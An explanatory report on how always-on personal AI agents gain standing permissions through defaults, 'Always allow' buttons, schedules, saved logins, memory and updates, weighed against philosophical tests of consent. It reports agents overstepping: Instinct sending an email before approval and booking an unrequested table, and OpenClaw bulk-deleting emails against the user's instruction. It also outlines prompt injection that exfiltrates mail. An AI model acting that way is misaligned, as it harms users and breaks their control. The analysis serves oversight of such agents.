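# How always-on personal AI agents gain authority without an explicit decision

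## What always-on personal agents are, and what counts as deciding to delegate

A **personal agent** is an AI system that acts for one person across their accounts and keeps working when they are away. Several technology companies released such agents to the general public in 2026. The agents read email, keep calendars, fill in forms and shop. They need their user's authority to do all of this, but it is often hard to say when the user gave it.

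Suppose a user connects an agent to her calendar in April to get a summary of the day each morning. She agrees to let it read her calendar. In June she tells it to check every new event for clashes. In August it proposes moving a call with her accountant. She is on a train, the proposal is sensible, and she taps the button that allows this action and later ones like it. In October an update adds the ability to reply to invitations. By December the agent moves meetings and accepts or declines invitations several times a week. Nothing has gone wrong, but she could not say when she decided to let software answer her invitations.

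The case is invented, but a real agent has the powers it describes. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google's help page for its personal agent, lists calendar actions that include replying to invitations, changing meeting times and cancelling events.

### The products so far

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, spread among enthusiasts in early 2026. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May 2026, and Gizmodo presented Google as the challenger in *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark*. Spark runs in Google's cloud and stays active after the user closes the app or locks the phone, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* (2026). Google opened it first to testers, then to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. In July it added subscribers of its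 cheaper Pro plan in the United States and Ultra subscribers elsewhere. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) and Google's help page both list the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria as excluded.

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported that it reached the United Kingdom on 24 November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December. OpenAI presented its agents, called dots, on 29 September. Individuals at first needed a $100-a-month plan, but on 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan and to Europe. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this expansion partly to cheaper computing.

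At launch, OpenAI left dots switched off for large organizations until an administrator enabled them, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described dots as "enabled by default" on the same Enterprise plan. An administrator who does nothing now lets dots into the company, whereas in October doing nothing kept them out.

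### What continuous running adds

A standard chatbot answers when someone types a question, and the exchange ends when they close the window. Google contrasts its own agent with these chatbots, saying it "can take proactive action on your behalf, under your direction." In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) thinks this ability to act without a prompt separates the new products from Siri and Alexa. He also reports that many early adopters already let certain tasks run automatically in the background, though this is his impression and not based on a count.

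The most obvious addition is background work. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, so it can watch apartment listings between conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse has a similar machine in Meta's cloud. The drawback is that the user is absent while the agent acts. Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a task runs while they are offline.

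Schedules are instructions that take effect at a set time or whenever a particular event occurs. Google's examples include a news summary every morning at eight and a revised itinerary whenever a flight is delayed. The user makes the request once, and the agent acts on it indefinitely. Google says that if someone switches Spark off and later switches it on again, paused schedules resume automatically. This presumably includes schedules the user has forgotten.

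Memory has a less visible effect, changing what a permission amounts to in practice even if its wording stays the same. According to *Introducing Muse*, Meta's agent can act on a detail that a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when it is about to send dinner invitations. An agent that may send invitations can do far more with that permission when it has a year of notes on whom its user likes to see than it could in its first week.

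The last addition is that the agent acts on its own initiative. OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask." In a launch demonstration Keverenge describes, a dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar, offered two meals with prices and waited for approval before ordering. The user decided on the meal but had not, at that moment, asked the agent to look at the calendar. OpenAI restricts such unprompted research to read-only tools, which limits what can go wrong, but reading someone's calendar is also a use of authority.

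### The parts of a permission

A **connector** is the link through which an agent reads from or acts in an outside service such as email. Companies also call it a "connected app" or "plugin," among other names. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who links a Google Drive account and can then ask ChatGPT to find a project brief and summarize the next steps. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Some connectors take almost no effort to set up. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* advertises a link to Gmail, Docs and Sheets "with zero setup required," and the company's help page requires only that Workspace, its suite of office programs, be connected to the Gemini apps. This suggests that a person who connected Workspace earlier, for the chatbot, has already connected it for the agent.

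The **scope** of a permission is the set of actions and data it covers. A user who connects an email account to Muse chooses whether the agent may only read mail or may also send it. These are two scopes on the same connector, and they differ greatly because only an agent that can send mail can make a mistake that reaches someone else's inbox.

An **approval prompt** asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In ChatGPT, it is a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons to decline or to allow the action once. A **standing permission** covers future actions without a new question each time. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users with some personal accounts can grant one on the same card by choosing "Always allow", which lets supported future actions go ahead without further prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer that button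 for actions that need additional safety review.

What an agent can do is separate from what it must ask about. OpenAI states that changing an app's permission setting does not disconnect the app or withdraw access that the outside service has already granted. An agent can therefore have a connector that can change a calendar while its settings require it to ask before every change. In the opening case, the user's agent may well have been technically able to move meetings since April, with the tap in August only removing the requirement to ask.

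### Three conditions for a decision

This report treats a grant of authority as real only if it happens at a **decision point**, a moment when the user is shown a specific power, can refuse it without losing much, and must act for the power to begin or continue. A notice that mentions "improved calendar features" fails the first condition. A screen that makes the user accept a new power or lose the whole product fails the second. A power that is switched on by default fails the third, however clearly the company describes it.

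Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for dots, easily pass this test. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before the dot pays, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The user is therefore approving one specific purchase. Refusing causes little inconvenience, since the user can still buy the items in the ordinary way, and the dot doesn't pay if the user does nothing.

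The tap on the train is harder to classify. The user had to act, so the third condition holds. Refusing was easy, because she could have allowed only the one change, although she would then have been prompted again the next week and the week after. The first condition is the problem, because the card described a single call with an accountant, while the power she created covers meetings that did not yet exist, with people she may not yet have met. She decided about the call, but it is doubtful that she decided about the rest. If the October update simply extended her earlier permission to invitations, it offered no decision point at all.

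This test allows broad delegation, such as handing a whole calendar to a human assistant, because a power can be specific and still be wide. "Move any meeting and answer any invitation without asking me" is a very wide power, but a user who sees that sentence and agrees to it has passed through a decision point. The first condition rules out a wide power presented as a narrow one.

The test is also limited because it establishes only that the user had a proper occasion to decide. A decision point is necessary for the kind of decision discussed here, but it may well be insufficient, because people can tap through it without thinking.

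### What the makers promise

All three large companies promise that the user stays in charge. Google writes that Spark "always operates under your direction" and will ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money. Its help page is more specific and more cautious. There, Google says Gemini "is designed to ask" before it sends communications, modifies the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms, but adds that its safeguards guarantee nothing and that the user's active supervision is the most important protection. It also advises against scheduling tasks that the user finds sensitive. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with a product that Google advertises as working "even while you're sleeping."

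Meta promises that users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, that Muse checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that it shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. A second program, Sentinel, allows or blocks each action that would reach the internet, or refers it to the user. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta's executives worried people who must approve every small action would start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once a user has authorized them.

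OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists its assurances under the heading "You're always in control." Users approve every purchase, can write rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and must change passwords themselves. OpenAI and Meta set much the same limits as Google, requiring the agent to ask before it spends money or sends messages.

These promises are useful because they put something close to a decision point before a payment, where an error does harm soonest. But they mostly cover single actions that the company has classed as sensitive. They don't address how a standing permission came about or whether the user would still choose it. For example, moving a meeting modifies the user's data, so by Google's description an agent should normally ask first. The agent in the opening case did ask, in August, about one call, and every change it has made since then rests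 on that answer. A company could therefore keep its promise exactly while the agent came to use authority far beyond anything the user had considered.

When an agent's authority grows in steps nobody decided on, we can ask whether that authority is legitimate, whether it is harmful, and what would restore the decision. Legitimacy and harm are separate questions. The December agent may be doing its user a lot of good, and she might approve all of it if someone explained it to her. That would make the arrangement harmless, but it wouldn't settle whether she had authorized it. She could also have made a careful, fully informed choice in April that turned out badly, and the agent's authority would still have been legitimate. The obvious way to restore the decision is to ask her again, but she was also asked in August, and that prompt is one of the reasons she can't name the date she decided.

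## Tracing how an agent came to hold its authority

The user with the calendar agent can't name the day she decided to let software answer her invitations, but she could probably work out how the agent got that power. Perhaps the company chose a setting for her, or she pressed a button, typed a password or received an update. Most of these events leave a trace in the product's settings or documentation, and she can usually tell from it whether she was given a choice.

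### Powers that come with set-up

OpenAI offers four permission levels for connected apps. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything in an app. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it must still ask before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it take actions OpenAI considers minor without asking, while it may ask about or refuse riskier ones. "Allow all actions" removes approval prompts for everything the app supports, and OpenAI warns that this setting carries elevated risk.

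Someone who never opens this menu gets "Allow low-risk actions", because OpenAI applies that level wherever no other policy overrides it. This gives ChatGPT a standing permission that she never chose and that will also cover apps she connects later. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing security settings and buying something. If ChatGPT treats all of these as higher-risk, the default leaves little room for damage. But the user still hasn't agreed to any specific power, because OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk.

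The widest permission level, "Allow all actions", is harder to turn on by accident because OpenAI leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. A user has to choose it for a particular app or connected account.

Defaults also give agents authority in workplaces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes describe a default, introduced in June 2026, that lets ChatGPT read from connected apps automatically. It must ask before taking actions that could have serious effects elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse. An administrator can choose a stricter setting, but the employee whose files ChatGPT reads may never see that choice. AI companies also change defaults after people have stopped looking at them. OpenAI listed the sharing of add-ons in Codex, its coding agent, as off by default for Enterprise customers on 21 May and on by default for eligible ones on 5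 June. Anthropic has changed Claude's default to "auto mode", in which Claude asks for permission less often.

A connector can also give an agent several powers at once. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the page for Claude's Gmail connector, has the heading "Draft replies, summarize threads, & search your inbox". The tools listed underneath can also send and forward messages, mark them as spam and create filters. A filter is a rule that Gmail keeps applying to incoming mail, so one that Claude created could go on sorting messages after the user disconnected Claude. Anthropic lists these tools openly, but a person who connects Gmail to find an old message is probably thinking about search.

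Google's bundle is larger. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists eight services under the single Workspace connection: Calendar, Docs, Drive, Gmail, Keep, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. Software has long bundled permissions this way. Android's permission groups, for example, granted related permissions automatically. Meta separates reading mail from sending it in Muse, which adds one more choice at set-up but shows that bundling isn't technically necessary.

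### "Always allow" in the middle of a task

OpenAI's approval card can offer up to four options. Declining the action or allowing it once applies only to that action. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current action and future low-risk ones through the same connected account, and "Always allow" covers a broader range. So a person who wants one meeting moved may see two buttons that move it and also approve future actions.

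OpenAI doesn't offer the "Always allow" button for actions that need additional safety review, for connections that became available automatically, or to members of managed workspaces, who use ChatGPT through an employer or school that sets the rules. Withholding it for automatic connections prevents one grant that nobody decided on from becoming the basis for another.

OpenAI doesn't give its reason for the workspace rule, but it is probably that an organization doesn't want a hurried employee to grant standing access to its records with one tap, and has administrators to set such policies. A freelancer may have just as many clients' secrets in her inbox, but she can grant that access with one tap and has no administrator. She is entitled to take risks with her own affairs that an employee can't take with an employer's, but her clients never agreed to the risk, and she is at least as likely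 as an employee to be thinking only about the meeting in front of her.

She can undo the tap in the settings for the connected account by choosing "Default", or "Reset" on some pages, which restores the inherited permission. Unless she has changed her account-wide setting, that permission is "Allow low-risk actions", not "Always ask". To have ChatGPT ask about everything again, she has to select "Always ask" herself.

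### Schedules that keep running

A schedule differs from the other routes because the user normally asks for it. But she rarely decides when it should end, so it matters that paused schedules resume when she turns Spark back on.

When a user turns Spark off, Google deletes the data saved in the agent's remote browser, including the cookies that keep it logged in to websites, but keeps the schedules. A user who turns Spark off in July and on again in September would have to sign in to those websites again, but wouldn't have to renew her schedules. Google also pauses schedules, rather than deleting them, when a user cancels her subscription. If she later resubscribes for one feature she misses, she may therefore also restart instructions that no longer fit her life.

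Meta's agent can carry standing requests too. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that a request to keep looking for a gift can remain active after the chat ends. ChatGPT can also follow activity in connected apps and act on it, if the user describes what to watch for and what to do. In both cases the original request is specific enough, but there may be little to remind the user that it still applies.

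A user of OpenClaw can agree to a schedule without knowing what the agent will do on it. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a list of things that the agent does periodically. The programmer Simon Willison published the installation instructions for an add-on that connects OpenClaw to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The instructions tell the agent to check whether at least four hours have passed since its last visit and, if so, to fetch a file from Moltbook's website and follow it. The user makes a decision when she installs the add-on, but after that, whoever controls the file can change what the agent tries to do.

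### Saved logins and remembered remarks

A website uses a cookie to recognize a browser that has already logged in. When Spark works in its remote browser, Google saves these cookies for later sessions and describes this as a convenience. The user can delete them at any time, and Google may delete them on her behalf. If Spark uses Chrome on her computer instead, it can reach every site she can, including those where she is already signed in.

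Access through a user's existing login is broader than access through a connector because it usually has no separate limits for the agent. A connector might let an agent read a calendar without changing it, while a login normally lets the agent do whatever the user could do on the site. Someone who signed in to her bank last week for her own purposes did not choose to let an agent work there.

Chrome asks permission the first time Spark needs to browse on a device, and Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. Spark also asks before using Google's own sign-in service, and in the remote browser it stops at other sign-in pages until the user takes over. With these confirmations, access to a signed-in site doesn't automatically become permission to use it. Their value depends on how well the user reads the plan, but they do give her a chance to refuse.

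Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. According to Meta, these include passwords that a person types into the agent's browser. This protects the passwords from leaks but doesn't limit what Muse can do once it is inside an account. A person who types a password to finish one order may not realize that Muse can use it again for the next order.

GeekRadar reports that Meta requires the user to approve each purchase Muse makes, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. One payment option also creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. This is about as clear a safeguard as any in these products, because the user must still review and agree to each order, however much access Muse has accumulated.

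Memory is the hardest route to document. Meta's Muse can act on a passing remark, and Google lets Gemini apply a "skill", a set of reusable instructions, whenever it seems relevant to a task. Neither company says that a remembered preference can replace a required approval. But suppose a user mentions that she likes to keep Friday afternoons free, and the agent already has permission to answer invitations. It might reasonably start declining invitations for that time. The agent would then be treating her preference as an instruction, and no settings menu would list the result as a permission.

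### Updates that widen an old permission

Anthropic once told users that Claude's Gmail connector was read-only and that Claude couldn't create, send or modify emails. In August 2026 it announced that Claude could draft and send replies. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that Claude could do this without asking, and that many users objected. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, "You control when it needs your approval."

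Google separates permission to read mail from permission to send it. An app that requested only read permission must show its users a consent screen again before it can send anything, but an app that requested both permissions at the start doesn't have to. It is unclear whether people who had connected Gmail before the change had to consent again. If they didn't, a tool that couldn't write to anyone when they connected it could now do so.

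Some of Anthropic's other rules reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude accesses the user's data only when she asks for something that requires it, and that on Team and Enterprise plans an owner must enable connectors before anyone can use them. The first rule limits when Claude acts, but it doesn't settle whether the user ever agreed to the wider set of actions Claude can now take.

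OpenAI has a stricter procedure for organizations. When it updated the apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox in March 2026, some of them gained the ability to change data. For Enterprise and Edu customers, OpenAI left the updated apps off by default and told administrators to review the actions and approve any additional scopes. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that administrators can also choose in advance, for many apps, how to treat actions added later. They can enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. An administrator who enables all of them has, in a sense, approved actions that don't exist yet.

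The same caution applies to tools that an organization connects itself through MCP, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an Enterprise or Edu administrator can refresh the list to bring in new actions, but they stay deselected until someone selects them. Enabling a new action therefore takes an explicit decision, provided the administrator can tell from its name what it does.

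Wording can weaken even a real request for approval. In April 2026 OpenAI gave its organization-wide SharePoint connector its own access, where previously it had depended on the access of the administrator who set it up. Microsoft's system requires an administrator to approve this, so the change couldn't happen silently. But the message asking for approval read "Reconnect SharePoint for better syncing", which mentions the benefit and not the new access. An administrator would have to look further to learn what the button granted.

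Individuals often get less than this when terms change. Instinct is a personal agent that people can use through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) promises reasonable efforts to notify users of material changes to how Instinct uses their information, and says that those who disagree should stop using the service. The policy covers data, not the agent's powers, but under a similar rule for powers, a user who objected to one new ability could refuse it only by giving up the whole assistant.

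### A permission record after twelve months

A **permission record** lists each standing permission with its scope, date, origin, last use and any decision behind it. The record below continues the invented case of the calendar user. She connected the agent on 3 April and draws up the record on 1 April the following year. Her email and calendar are with different companies, so she connected her email separately.

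| Standing permission | Since | Route | Last use | Did she decide on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her calendar | 3 April | Connector she set up | 1 April | Yes, for a morning summary |
| Read her files, notes and contacts | 3 April | Bundled with the calendar | 12 November | No |
| Take low-risk actions in any connected app | 3 April | Default at set-up | 31 March | No |
| Check new events for clashes | 9 June | Schedule she requested | 31 March | Yes |
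| Read her email | 2 July | Connector she set up | 1 April | Yes, and she left sending off |
| Move meetings | 20 August | "Always allow" | 30 March | Only for one call |
| Use her supermarket account | 11 September | Saved login | 18 September | Only for one order |
| Answer invitations | 14 October | Product update | 31 March | No |
| Send email replies | 5 November | "Always allow" | 27 March | Only for one note to a plumber |
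| Keep Friday afternoons free | 21 November | Remembered remark | 26 March | No |
| Check fares to Lisbon every morning | 6 January | Schedule that resumed | 1 April | Only for a trip in November |
| Use sites open in her own browser | 2 February | Saved logins | 2 February | Only for a parking permit |

Three of the twelve permissions were each granted by a specific decision: reading the calendar, checking for clashes and reading email. Some of the other judgments are debatable. This count leaves out the Lisbon fare checks because she requested them in the autumn for a trip that is now over. They stopped when she switched the agent off over the holidays and resumed on 6 January along with everything else. Counting her original request as enough would bring the total to four.

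The agent hasn't used three of the undecided permissions since early February or before: the files and notes, the supermarket account and the sites in her browser. She could remove these and probably never notice. The agent regularly uses the other six, and some, such as moving meetings and sending replies, affect other people. So removing only the idle permissions would leave most of the problem in place.

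She tapped a button twice, typed a password, made a remark about Fridays and agreed to let the agent use her browser. A company checking its logs could find something she did near most of these permissions and might call it consent. The record is useful because it shows what she was deciding at the time alongside what the agent may do now.

Producing such a record for a real agent would take some work. OpenAI's settings distinguish permissions that were set for one account from inherited ones, and Meta promises a full history of what Muse has done. Google shows the schedules attached to each task and the files that Spark has read or changed. OpenAI's console for organizations comes closest to a single list, since administrators can open a workspace agent and see its connected apps, memory files, schedules and recent activity. A person with a private account would benefit at least as much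 from such a list, because she has nobody else to check it for her.

### What permissions allow together

Twelve permissions form 66 pairs, and nobody asked the user about any of those pairs. Most are harmless, but a few let the agent do something that neither permission allows alone.

Reading and sending email is the plainest example. An agent with both permissions can forward a confidential letter from her lawyer to the wrong person. With read access alone, it may learn a great deal but can't email any of it to someone else, and with send access alone, it can't see the correspondence it might leak. According to the record, she allowed reading in July and deliberately left sending off. Four months later she tapped "Always allow" under a short reply to a plumber, which gave the agent the combination of permissions she had avoided.

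The combination also helps attackers. An agent that reads mail reads text written by strangers, and some of it may contain a **prompt injection**, an instruction hidden in a message or web page to make the agent misbehave. Google gives the example of an instruction that makes the agent send the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user's knowledge. This attack can work only if the agent reads the stranger's text, has access to something private and can send it out.

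Google warns that Gemini may share information from connected apps with the websites it visits, so an agent that can browse may disclose a user's information even if she doesn't let it send email. An agent that can both read email and browse might also get into accounts the user never connected, because many websites send password-reset links by email and the agent could open them. The confirmations described earlier reduce this danger, as does Meta's use of a separate program to check what leaves the machine.

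Sometimes no attacker is involved. For example, the record might show that an update let the agent answer invitations, and that the agent had stored the user's remark about keeping Friday afternoons free. Together, these may lead it to decline a Friday afternoon meeting with her most important client. She would probably have wanted the agent to ask first, but each permission seemed too minor for anyone to ask how the two would combine.

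### Which failures come from accumulated authority

The reported failures of personal agents have several causes, and only some involve permissions that grew. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, an organization that promotes AI governance, collected cases from the press in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026). She uses them to argue for more specific permissions. The argument is good, but more specific permissions wouldn't have prevented all of these failures.

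In the first case, which TechCrunch reported, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. She described the email as innocuous. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a fuller first-hand account of a similar failure. Instinct was helping Bhatia draft a reply to a company's press representative and sent it before Bhatia had explicitly approved the final text. This looks like a mistake about a single approval, because Bhatia was willing to have Instinct send the email, but not yet. It wasn't permission creep, although the mistake was possible only because Instinct had the power to send email. Stanton's case is harder to classify because the published account doesn't establish what she had allowed beforehand.

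The restaurant booking is a clearer error. Forbes reported in August that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. The agent went beyond an instruction it had just received, so the error can be explained without a default or an update. A rule requiring approval before any booking would have prevented it, however the agent had gained its permissions.

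TechCrunch also reported that one Instinct tester received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account. The user had made a decision and the product failed to carry it out, so the fault lies in revocation. It is unclear from the report whether the summary came from stored messages or from access that hadn't ended. Bhatia notes that disconnecting Gmail from Instinct doesn't delete the emails it has already stored, and that users reportedly have to request deletion separately. Asking users for permission again will therefore do little to fix permission creep if the agent keeps using stored data after they refuse.

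The best-known OpenClaw failure happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In posts on X in February 2026, she described telling the agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. She said the method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait in the process.

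Yue's agent lost a limit she had set, although its permissions hadn't grown. The limit existed only as a sentence in the agent's working memory, so nothing outside the agent could enforce it. After the unapproved email, Bhatia told Instinct to always ask for permission, which is a sensible request but may have the same weakness. A setting that blocks the action until the user approves it is safer than an instruction the agent has to remember.

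None of these cases clearly shows harm from permission creep. Creep may be rare or rarely harmful, or the people who count incidents may be looking for something else. In late October 2026, the security firm Manifold opened a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. According to Vogel, 42 of them became public in the last four months of that period. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes a separate database of 354 agent incidents from December 2024 to September 2026, of which 127 involved confirmed harm. The database includes stolen credentials and attacks in which criminals used agents as tools.

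The gap between 59 and 354 presumably reflects what each archive counts as an incident, so neither figure is a good measure of how often personal agents go wrong. Both would also leave out the calendar agent. It moves meetings and answers invitations every week under permissions its user never considered, but there is nothing to report until it makes a mistake, such as declining the wrong invitation.

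## Testing whether an accumulated permission was consented to

The calendar user never decided to grant nine of the twelve permissions in her record, although a company might still say she consented to most of them. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to give permission, mostly with governments and doctors in mind, but their tests fit an agent's permissions fairly well.

### What consent changes

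Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". The summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* reports that Simmons, a philosopher, defined consent in 1976 as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Normally only the user is free to act in her inbox and calendar, so a stranger who answered her invitations would wrong her even if he answered them well.

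Most accounts of consent require that the person be competent, informed and free to refuse, and that she give some sign of agreement. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, point out that a person can be informed without being told. A doctor who needs an operation may already know everything the surgeon would explain, and an engineer who builds email connectors doesn't need a list of what they can do. Most other users are competent and can usually refuse a calendar feature safely, so the condition most often in doubt is whether they were informed.

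The user's consent also covers only what she has the right to permit. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) notes that agreements that burden outsiders are no longer presumed to be socially valuable. A client who wrote to the user in confidence hasn't agreed to let an agent read the letter, whatever permissions the user approved.

### A click without reading

*Consent Does Not Require Communication*, by Alexander, Hurd and Westen, argues that consent is an attitude that changes what others may do even if nobody learns of it. This view is attractive because it leaves people in control of their own boundaries without having to announce them. A rival view holds that consent is a communication and works only if the other person understands it.

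These two accounts treat an unread click similarly. Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that both hold that consent covers an action only if the person intends to permit it. Someone who taps "Always allow" while thinking only of a call with her accountant intends to permit one change. On the first account, she therefore consents only to that change. On the second, the company has received a signal, but she hasn't communicated a permission she never meant to give.

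Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, rejects the requirement that both accounts share. He argues that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will, and that the public meaning of that behaviour can override what the person privately had in mind. In an example from Woodard, a host tells a friend to bring her dog, believing it is a Golden Retriever. The friend may still bring the dog even though it is a Labrador. By the same reasoning, the label on a button matters, and the meaning of "Always allow" is fairly clear. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that a man who tells the police they may search his home has consented even if he plans to turn them away.

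But that man knew what he was saying. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, the philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person who consents must believe her act will change what someone else may do. The woman on the train believed that her tap would let the agent move one call. Puryear reports that Simmons later accepted that people can sometimes bind themselves without realizing it. For example, a man who orders in a restaurant without realizing he has to pay still owes the money if his ignorance is inexcusable.

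Her case therefore depends partly on what she should have known. Two words on a button are easy to read, so she should arguably have known that the permission would last, but she could hardly have known which actions it would cover if the company sorts them into categories she has never seen. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which Levinson and Pozen quote, a click on "I Accept" shows only that customers realize they are agreeing to something, not that they know what it is. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had proposed in 1960 that such customers give "blanket assent" to any terms that aren't unreasonable or indecent, but don't assent to the specific terms. Blanket assent might cover an agent that adds travel time to a calendar entry, but it is much harder to apply to one that writes to people in her name.

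### When silence counts as agreement

When a permission comes from a default or an update, the user may not have clicked anything to accept it, so the company has to argue that they gave **tacit consent** by continuing to use the agent. Locke thought people tacitly consent to a government by using land under its jurisdiction, for example by walking on the roads, as class notes from Pomona College explain. He also thought people can withdraw tacit consent but not express consent.

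In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that staying in a country doesn't show consent to its government if, like a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages, a person has no real choice to leave. He compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when he would have to leap into the ocean to escape it. The comparison only partly fits a personal agent, because the user can disconnect her calendar in a minute without harm. But the man was asleep when he was carried aboard, and she was just as unaware of the default that applied on her first day. Hume adds that tacit consent is possible only where someone believes the matter depends on his choice, and a user who doesn't know that a setting exists has no such belief about it.

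Earlier in the essay, Hume describes how authority might have begun among people who never agreed to be governed. A chieftain intervened in particular emergencies. Because the interventions were useful, they became more frequent, which gradually produced a habit of **acquiescence**, in which people know of the conduct and don't object. Hume calls this acquiescence voluntary and "therefore precarious". The calendar agent's authority grew similarly, one sensible proposal at a time. Hume was willing to find another basis for government where consent was missing because he thought people couldn't live together safely without government, an argument that would be difficult to make for automatic replies to invitations.

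Tacit consent still has defenders. Puryear describes a sign at a port terminal in Barbados stating that anyone who enters consents to a search. A traveller who reads it and walks in has consented, even if he is thinking only about getting into town. Puryear also imagines a party where the host announces that anyone who stays past ten agrees to pay towards the cleaning. A guest who hears this and loses track of time still owes the money. If he is right, a user who reads about an agent's new power and forgets it may have consented too. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent more cautiously, as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. On that view, the user could rebut the company's claim that she consented by showing that she never saw the notice.

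In Simmons's example, a company chairman announces a mandatory board meeting for Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have consented. Simmons set five conditions for consent by silence, which the table applies to three ways an agent gains authority. Tapping "Always allow" is an act, but the user was silent about everything in that permission beyond the one call, so the conditions apply to that part.

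| Condition | Unread default | "Always allow" tap | Wider scope announced by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that her consent is at issue | No | Only for one call | Only if she reads it and it asks for a decision |
| She has a reasonable period to object and knows how | No | Yes | Only if the email provides both |
| She knows when that period ends | No | Yes, it ends with her tap | Only if the email gives a date |
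| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, once she finds the setting | Yes, she can allow the call once | Not if she has to leave the service |
| Objecting has no extremely harmful consequences | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |

The unread default fails the first three conditions because nobody asked her about the setting. Even if many people would have chosen the same setting, her silence wouldn't count as consent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raised a similar complaint about an earlier OpenAI agent. OpenAI told users that they were always in control, while a setting that let it train models on their data was on by default for many of them.

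The tap does much better and fails only where it went beyond the call, which a card that stated the full power would fix.

Whether the email passes depends on how the company writes it. Suppose it names the new power, gives her two weeks and includes a button to refuse only that power. If she reads it and does nothing, her silence can count as consent under Simmons's conditions. A decision point is stricter because she must act before the power begins. The stricter rule is justified because the chairman can see that the board members are in the room and awake, but a company that hears nothing back usually can't tell whether the customer agreed or never opened the message.

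### How far one consent reaches

Even real consent has limits, and these can be unclear. Woodard imagines lending a friend her summer home, which leaves open whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. Dougherty answers such questions with what he calls the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022) sets out in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. An action falls within someone's consent if she has given consent and not revoked it, and if the evidence available at the time of the action sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intended to cover it. Any further evidence that the other party had a duty to gather must support the same interpretation.

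The friend can consider customs about house guests, past visits and what she knows about the owner. She can also ask. How much evidence she needs depends partly on what would happen if she were wrong.

On this test, the tap in August is fair evidence that the user would accept changes to other routine calls. It is poor evidence about a job interview or a funeral, where a mistake would do her far more harm. It is almost no evidence about answering invitations, which the agent couldn't do until October. The agent could also have sent her a short message to ask, so it had little excuse for acting on a doubtful reading.

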